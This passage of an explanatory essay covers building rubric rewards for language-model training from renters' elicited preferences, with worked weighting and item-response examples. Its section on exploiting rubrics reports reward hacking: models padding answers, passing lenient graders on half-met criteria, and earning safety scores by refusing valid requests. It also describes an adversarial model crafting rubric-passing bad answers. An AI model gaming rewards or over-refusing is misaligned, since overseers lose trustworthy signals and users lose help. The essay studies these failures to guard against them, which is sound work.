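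Weights can come from the renter's choices, using the same formula that tested her constructs. If the formula gives 2.1 for saying what to do first and 0.9 for admitting doubt, dividing each by the total gives weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The simpler method is to label items by importance and give each label a fixed weight. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave "essential" items a weight of 1, "important" ones 0.7 and "optional" ones 0.3, but warned that fixed weights can be brittle.

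In the last step, it helps to predict the held-back choices twice, once from ratings on her original construct and once from the graders' marks on the items. If the ratings predict 75% of her choices and the items only 60%, the construct was fine, but the wording of the items failed to capture part of it.

### Constructs that resist conversion

The renter likes one caveat and hates ten. If a developer rewards each additional caveat, the model will learn to write ten. Splitting the construct into two items helps. "Names at least one fact that is in doubt" could earn a point, and "has more than three caveats" could lose one. An answer with one caveat then scores 1, while answers with none, four or ten score 0. But the renter may think ten caveats are worse than none, and this rubric scores them the same. The cutoff of three should also come from her.

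Other constructs, such as "short", change meaning with context, so the developer has to write a separate rubric item for each kind of request. Cultural context is harder to put into words. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* reports that AI judges and human experts systematically disagreed on criteria involving implicit cultural knowledge.

In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) suggest sharing criteria such as factual accuracy across languages and writing separate criteria in each language for things like formality. They point to Japanese and Korean forms of address, which depend on who is speaking to whom. Separate criteria would keep the German raters' distinction between "du" and "Sie" without imposing it on Americans.

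Constructs about how the rater felt are probably the hardest to convert into rubrics or rewards. The renter who said that an answer "talks down to me" pointed to its explanation of what a deposit is. A model could learn to drop that explanation and still sound condescending. People could grade the feeling directly instead, but they may not agree.

People who help write a criterion can still apply it differently. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, had three students of Korean language and literature help write a 100-point rubric and then score 30 essays with it. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, their combined scores reached 0.82 for the total, but only 0.23 to 0.41 for natural phrasing and two kinds of creativity.

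For such qualities, a developer can have people compare answers instead of checking items. Shan and Shao describe a speech system, Step-Audio-R1.5, whose developers used rubrics for content and consistency but ordinary preference comparisons for tone and naturalness. For the renter's construct, raters could say which of two answers talks down to them more. A small reward model trained on their choices would supply one of the rubric's scores.

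### Weights that hide a disagreement

The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted average:

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Each s is the answer's score on one criterion and each w is that criterion's weight. The scores are usually 0 or 1, but they can also be on a scale. Suppose two new graders rate the heater answers from 1 to 5. On average, they give answer A a 5 for saying what to do first and a 2 for admitting doubt. Answer C gets a 1.5 on the first criterion and a 5 on the second.

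One group of renters mostly wants to know what to do, so its weights are 0.7 and 0.3. Answer A then scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 2 = 4.1. Another group has the opposite weights:

| Weight on the first step | Weight on admitting doubt | Answer A | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 4.1 | 2.55 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 3.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

Each group has a clear favorite. If the groups are the same size and the developer averages their weights, A wins by a quarter of a point, which looks like mild agreement. The result is also fragile, because C overtakes A if the weight on the first step drops below 0.46.

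Before giving the two groups separate rubrics, the developer should check whether another answer would satisfy both. If the graders give answer B a 4 on both criteria, as the renter did, it scores 4 under any weights. The first group would lose only a tenth of a point with B instead of A, and the second group would like B slightly better than C. Different weights matter most when no answer does well on every criterion. A disagreement about direction is more serious, since no answer can both include citations and leave them out.

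The total can also reflect decisions that people may not think of as weighting. In Park and Han's study, essays by language models scored an average of 18.35 points higher than the students' essays. Nearly half of that gap came from spelling and suitable register, on which almost every AI essay got full marks. The students had the highest average for natural phrasing and creative content. Half of the rubric's points were for expression, compared with 10 of 45 in the official framework it drew on. Different weights could have made the gap much smaller.

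A single rubric is the simplest option and makes sense for criteria people agree on, but merging everyone's criteria into one can delete their disagreements. Fu and colleagues had a model merge the criteria from their five simulated roles into a list of at most 20, and told it to remove contradictory criteria as artifacts of one perspective. If a lawyer wants every option and a tenant wants one clear step, this procedure may drop both criteria, even though each describes what a real person needs.

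With group rubrics, the developer sorts raters by their constructs and weights and gives each group its own list of criteria. Sorting by age or nationality instead would work poorly unless the interviews show that it matches the differences in constructs and weights. The chatbot also has to identify which group a user belongs to, perhaps by asking whether they want a plan or a full list of options.

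Personal rubrics suit people best in principle, but estimating 12 weights from one person's 40 choices would be very unreliable. It seems better to start from the group's weights and shift toward the person's own as they make more choices. Personal rubrics can also reward bad behavior. Someone who enjoys flattery would teach the chatbot to flatter, so accuracy and safety shouldn't depend on personal weights.

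### Inferring quality from the pattern of passes

In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) replace the weighted average with a method from educational testing. A student who solves a hard problem tells the examiner something different from one who solves an easy problem, even if each is worth a point. Their method treats an answer as the student and each criterion as a test question. The probability that an answer of quality z passes is

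P(pass) = Φ(a(z − b))

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability. The difficulty b is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. A small neural network predicts a and b from the text of the question and the criterion. The computer then finds the quality z that best fits all of the answer's passes and fails, assuming most answers are near average, and uses z as the reward.

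For example, suppose the criterion "says what to do first" has a difficulty of 0, so an average answer passes it half the time, and "names the fact that is in doubt" has a difficulty of 2, so an average answer passes it about 2% of the time. Both have a discrimination of 1, and quality follows a standard normal curve. An answer that passes only the easy criterion gets a reward of 0.43, while one that passes only the hard criterion gets 0.62. If both criteria were worth equal points, the two answers would get the same reward.

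Breaking ties is useful because training works by comparing several answers to the same question. On medical questions, the method separated 83.3% of the pairs of answers that passed the same number of criteria. Yazdani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with these rewards. Across four datasets, its answers met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than those of the same model trained with the weighted average. The method can also choose which criteria to check, and with half as many checks, it came within 0.1 points of the weighted average with all the checks. Each result comes from one training run. The evaluation counted passed criteria, so it doesn't show that people would like the answers better.

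The method's main assumption is that answers vary in one shared quality, and that better answers are more likely to pass every criterion. This is a problem for elicited constructs. A construct that is best at a middle value doesn't fit, and neither do the renter's ratings of the heater answers, in which admitting doubt went with being less direct. The model doesn't allow negative discrimination, so at most it could give very little influence to a criterion that runs against the others. The assumption also fails for two groups with opposite preferences, because they don't share a single standard of quality.

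An item can also be difficult to satisfy without being important. Few answers may cite a court case, but the renter might not care if they did. The method seems most useful within a cluster of items that measure the same thing, such as five signs that an answer admits doubt. The developer could then weight the clusters by how much raters value each one.

### Criteria from people and from models

Writing items by hand is slow, so it matters whether a model can do it as well. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 1,147 pairs of answers on which AI judges tend to go wrong, for instance because the worse answer was longer or looked more professional. Experts wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. The researchers then measured how often AI judges picked the answer that people had preferred:

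| Judge | No rubric | Rubric the judge wrote | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Human-written rubrics raised seven judges' scores by 22 to 28 percentage points, and most gained close to 27. Writing more criteria didn't help the models. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Newer models may write better rubrics, though human-written ones helped GPT-5.1 at least as much as the much weaker GPT-4o-mini. The gains would probably be smaller for all the judges on ordinary pairs.

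One prompt asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years, without giving an interest rate. Under the human rubric, a good answer asks for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, so it passed an answer that assumed 3% and failed one that asked for the rate. The renter's criterion "admits what it does not know" would have caught this mistake.

*RubricBench* doesn't test constructs like the renter's, however. The experts wrote criteria from the prompt alone, without seeing any answers. A senior reviewer kept only the criteria that two annotators agreed on and removed anything subjective. That process would have excluded "talks down to me". The result shows that human knowledge of what a prompt requires is valuable, but it doesn't cover a rater's sense of how answers differ.

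Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written by a model worked about as well for training as rubrics written by physicians, as long as the model saw a good reference answer. They trained a small model with rubrics for 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested it on 1,000 others. It scored 34.8% with physician-written rubrics, 35.9% with rubrics a model wrote using a reference answer, and 32.0% with rubrics a model wrote without one. Models may therefore need some evidence of what experts want, and a finished answer can provide it. A rater's construct with an example for each pole might serve the same purpose for matters of taste, but nobody seems to have tried this.

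Experts and ordinary users also name different things. A study that first appeared in 2024, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* by Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), compared criteria from ten experts, ten lay users and five language models. Half of the experts were dietitians and half were math teachers. The lay users had previously gone to such professionals for help. Everyone wrote criteria after reading a prompt, then revised them after reading three AI answers. Here are some of the average numbers of criteria for nutrition, before and after seeing the answers:

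| Subject of the criterion | Dietitians | Lay users | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of the diet | 1.2, then 2.0 | 0, then 0 | 1.2, then 0.2 |
| Asking follow-up questions | 2.6, then 0.6 | 0, then 0.4 | 0, then 0 |
| Being easy to understand | 0, then 4.2 | 0.6, then 1.8 | 1.2, then 0.4 |
| Visual layout | 0, then 1.4 | 1.8, then 1.6 | 0.4, then 0.2 |

The dietitians gave exact limits, such as cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. Lay users wanted plain language and clear layout. The models, which are all now old and were given minimal instructions, mostly restated the prompt and sometimes contradicted the experts. One model's criteria called for an answer to explain how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, while a dietitian didn't want the term used at all.

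Each group had only five people per subject, so the exact numbers don't mean much. But the dietitians thought of readability only after they saw the answers, which is a good reason to show outputs even to experts. Their interest in follow-up questions fell at the same stage, so reading the answers may have narrowed their attention. Criteria drift can evidently remove useful criteria as well as add them, so a developer should keep the first list and let people add to it.

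### Criteria drawn from pairs of answers

OnlineRubrics, the method Rezaei and colleagues tested, resembles an elicitation interview with a language model in the rater's place. During training, the current model and an earlier version of it answer the same prompt. Another model compares the two answers, lists the differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, and turns the important ones into weighted criteria. It repeats this for eight pairs of answers and removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria per prompt.

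The researchers started with human-written rubrics and trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. They then measured how often an AI judge preferred its answers to a fixed set of answers in a benchmark called AlpacaEval. The last column adjusts for length, because AI judges tend to favor long answers:

| Criteria used in training | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
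| Human-written | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (comparing with the starting model) | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Human-written, plus criteria from pairs (comparing with the previous step) | 55.0% | 30.4% |

Comparing two answers produced more useful criteria than looking at one. This supports Kelly's idea that people see a quality more easily in a contrast, but only indirectly, because no person made the comparisons. Criteria from pairs raised the win rate by up to 8.6 points over human-written rubrics alone, but by at most 3.5 points after the adjustment for length.

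The timing of a comparison may matter as much as the comparison itself. Rezaei and colleagues describe a rubric that gives full credit for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky. An answer that also includes an irrelevant fact about acids gets the same credit, and whoever wrote the rubric had no reason to expect that addition. A developer who uses interviews could pause training, show raters old and new answers side by side, and ask how they differ. Even ten short interviews could reveal a new habit before further training reinforces it.

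### How models exploit an incomplete rubric

A model in training repeats whatever earns points. If the renter's rubric has an item for saying that the deadline depends on location, the model may start saying this about questions that involve no deadline. If the rubric has an item for naming a doubtful fact, the model may express doubt about something trivial. Both answers would pass without helping her know what to check, a problem called reward hacking.

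Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separate two causes of reward hacking, one of which is mistakes by the grader. They trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, then had three stronger models check the criteria it had newly learned to pass. Early in training, all three rejected 39% of these passes. By the end, they rejected 65%. With a better grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

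The grader's mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. It passed answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for things the answer only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. The most common single mistake was marking a two-part criterion as met when the answer satisfied only one part. This is a strong reason to write one requirement per item. For example, "Names the doubtful fact and says how to check it" should become two items.

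The other cause is the rubric. With the better grader, the three stronger models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

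Mahmoud and colleagues think this happened because about 90% of the rubrics' weight was for including something and less than 9% was for avoiding something or being correct. Longer answers include more, so they earn more points. On HealthBench, the split was 76% to 23%. The evidence is correlational, and the judges without a rubric were AI models that may have biases. The explanation is still plausible, because a rubric's author can list the facts an answer needs but not every way an answer can go wrong.

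Elicited constructs may help a little here because each has two poles. The unwanted poles, such as "lists everything", "talks down to me" and "sounds certain throughout", describe things to avoid, and the interviewer gets them without asking for faults. A developer who keeps only the preferred poles would lose this advantage. But the renter can object only to faults she has seen or can imagine, and a model in training will produce new ones.

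In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for such faults before training. In one of their examples, a rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France gives full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. In their system, one model writes bad answers that pass the rubric and another revises the rubric to catch them, for up to seven rounds. On nine sets of answer pairs, the repaired rubrics gave the better answer the higher score 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt.

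This could work well with interviews. The attacking model writes an answer that passes every item in the renter's rubric, and the interviewer shows it to her alongside two answers she likes. If she says how it differs, her reply becomes a new item. If she doesn't notice anything wrong, either the answer is fine or it has a fault she can't see.

The developer also has to keep checking during training, and *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a simple way to do this. Every 20 training steps, the usual judge and a stronger one grade the model's answers to questions unlike the training questions. If the usual judge's scores keep rising and the stronger judge's don't, the model is learning to score well with the usual judge rather than to answer better. But two judges with the same incomplete rubric can make the same mistake, so some people should also compare the answers without a rubric.

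### Safety criteria that raters would not name

The lay users in Szymanski and colleagues' study wrote no criteria about the safety of a diet, even after reading the answers. One of the dietitians added a rule against paleo diets and carb cycling because an answer had recommended them. Models don't reliably write good safety criteria either. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the safety pairs in *RubricBench*, it was right 25% to 29% of the time with its own rubrics and 89% to 91% with human ones. Unlike the human rubrics, the model's own often didn't cover when a chatbot should refuse.

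In the deposit example, suppose an answer advises the renter to threaten to report her landlord to the tax authorities unless she gets her money back. In some places this could count as extortion. She might still love the answer, because it would help her stand up to her landlord. More interviews with renters probably wouldn't produce a criterion that catches this problem, so a lawyer has to add one.

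The developer should also make the safety criterion a condition, so that any answer that fails it scores 0. If "doesn't recommend an illegal threat" were instead part of the weighted average, with a weight of 0.2, an answer that failed only that criterion would score 0.8. A sound answer that failed only to say what to do first, with a weight of 0.3, would score 0.7. Zhang and colleagues likewise suggest separating hard constraints from soft ones, after finding that AI judges sometimes identified a broken requirement but still chose the answer because its explanation was better.

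Such conditions need narrow wording. Shan and Shao describe models that earn high safety scores by refusing valid requests. A condition like "Gives no legal advice that could backfire" would push a model toward refusing to help the renter at all, while the ban on illegal threats still lets it help her write a firm letter.

### A test that nobody has run

No published study seems to have turned repertory grids or ladders into a rubric and used it to grade or train a language model. The closest experiments use criteria that experts wrote from prompts or that models wrote from pairs of answers.

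A developer could run a first test without training a model. Interviewers would build one rubric from 30 renters' constructs, and a language model would write another of the same length for the same prompts. A third rubric would combine the two, and all three would include the same safety conditions. A model would then write 16 answers to each of 100 new prompts, and one judge would pick the best answer to each prompt under each rubric. Renters who had not been interviewed would compare the chosen answers without seeing the rubrics, and housing lawyers would check those answers for mistakes.

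Picking the best of 16 answers can also reward one that exploits the rubric, though the risk is much smaller than with training. If renters prefer the answers chosen with the combined rubric and the lawyers find no more errors in them, the developer would have good reason to pay for a training run. If renters can't tell the answers apart, the interviews may have added nothing to what the model could write by itself, or converting them into rubric items may have lost what they added. Having a few of the original renters rate the same answers on their own constructs would help distinguish these explanations.
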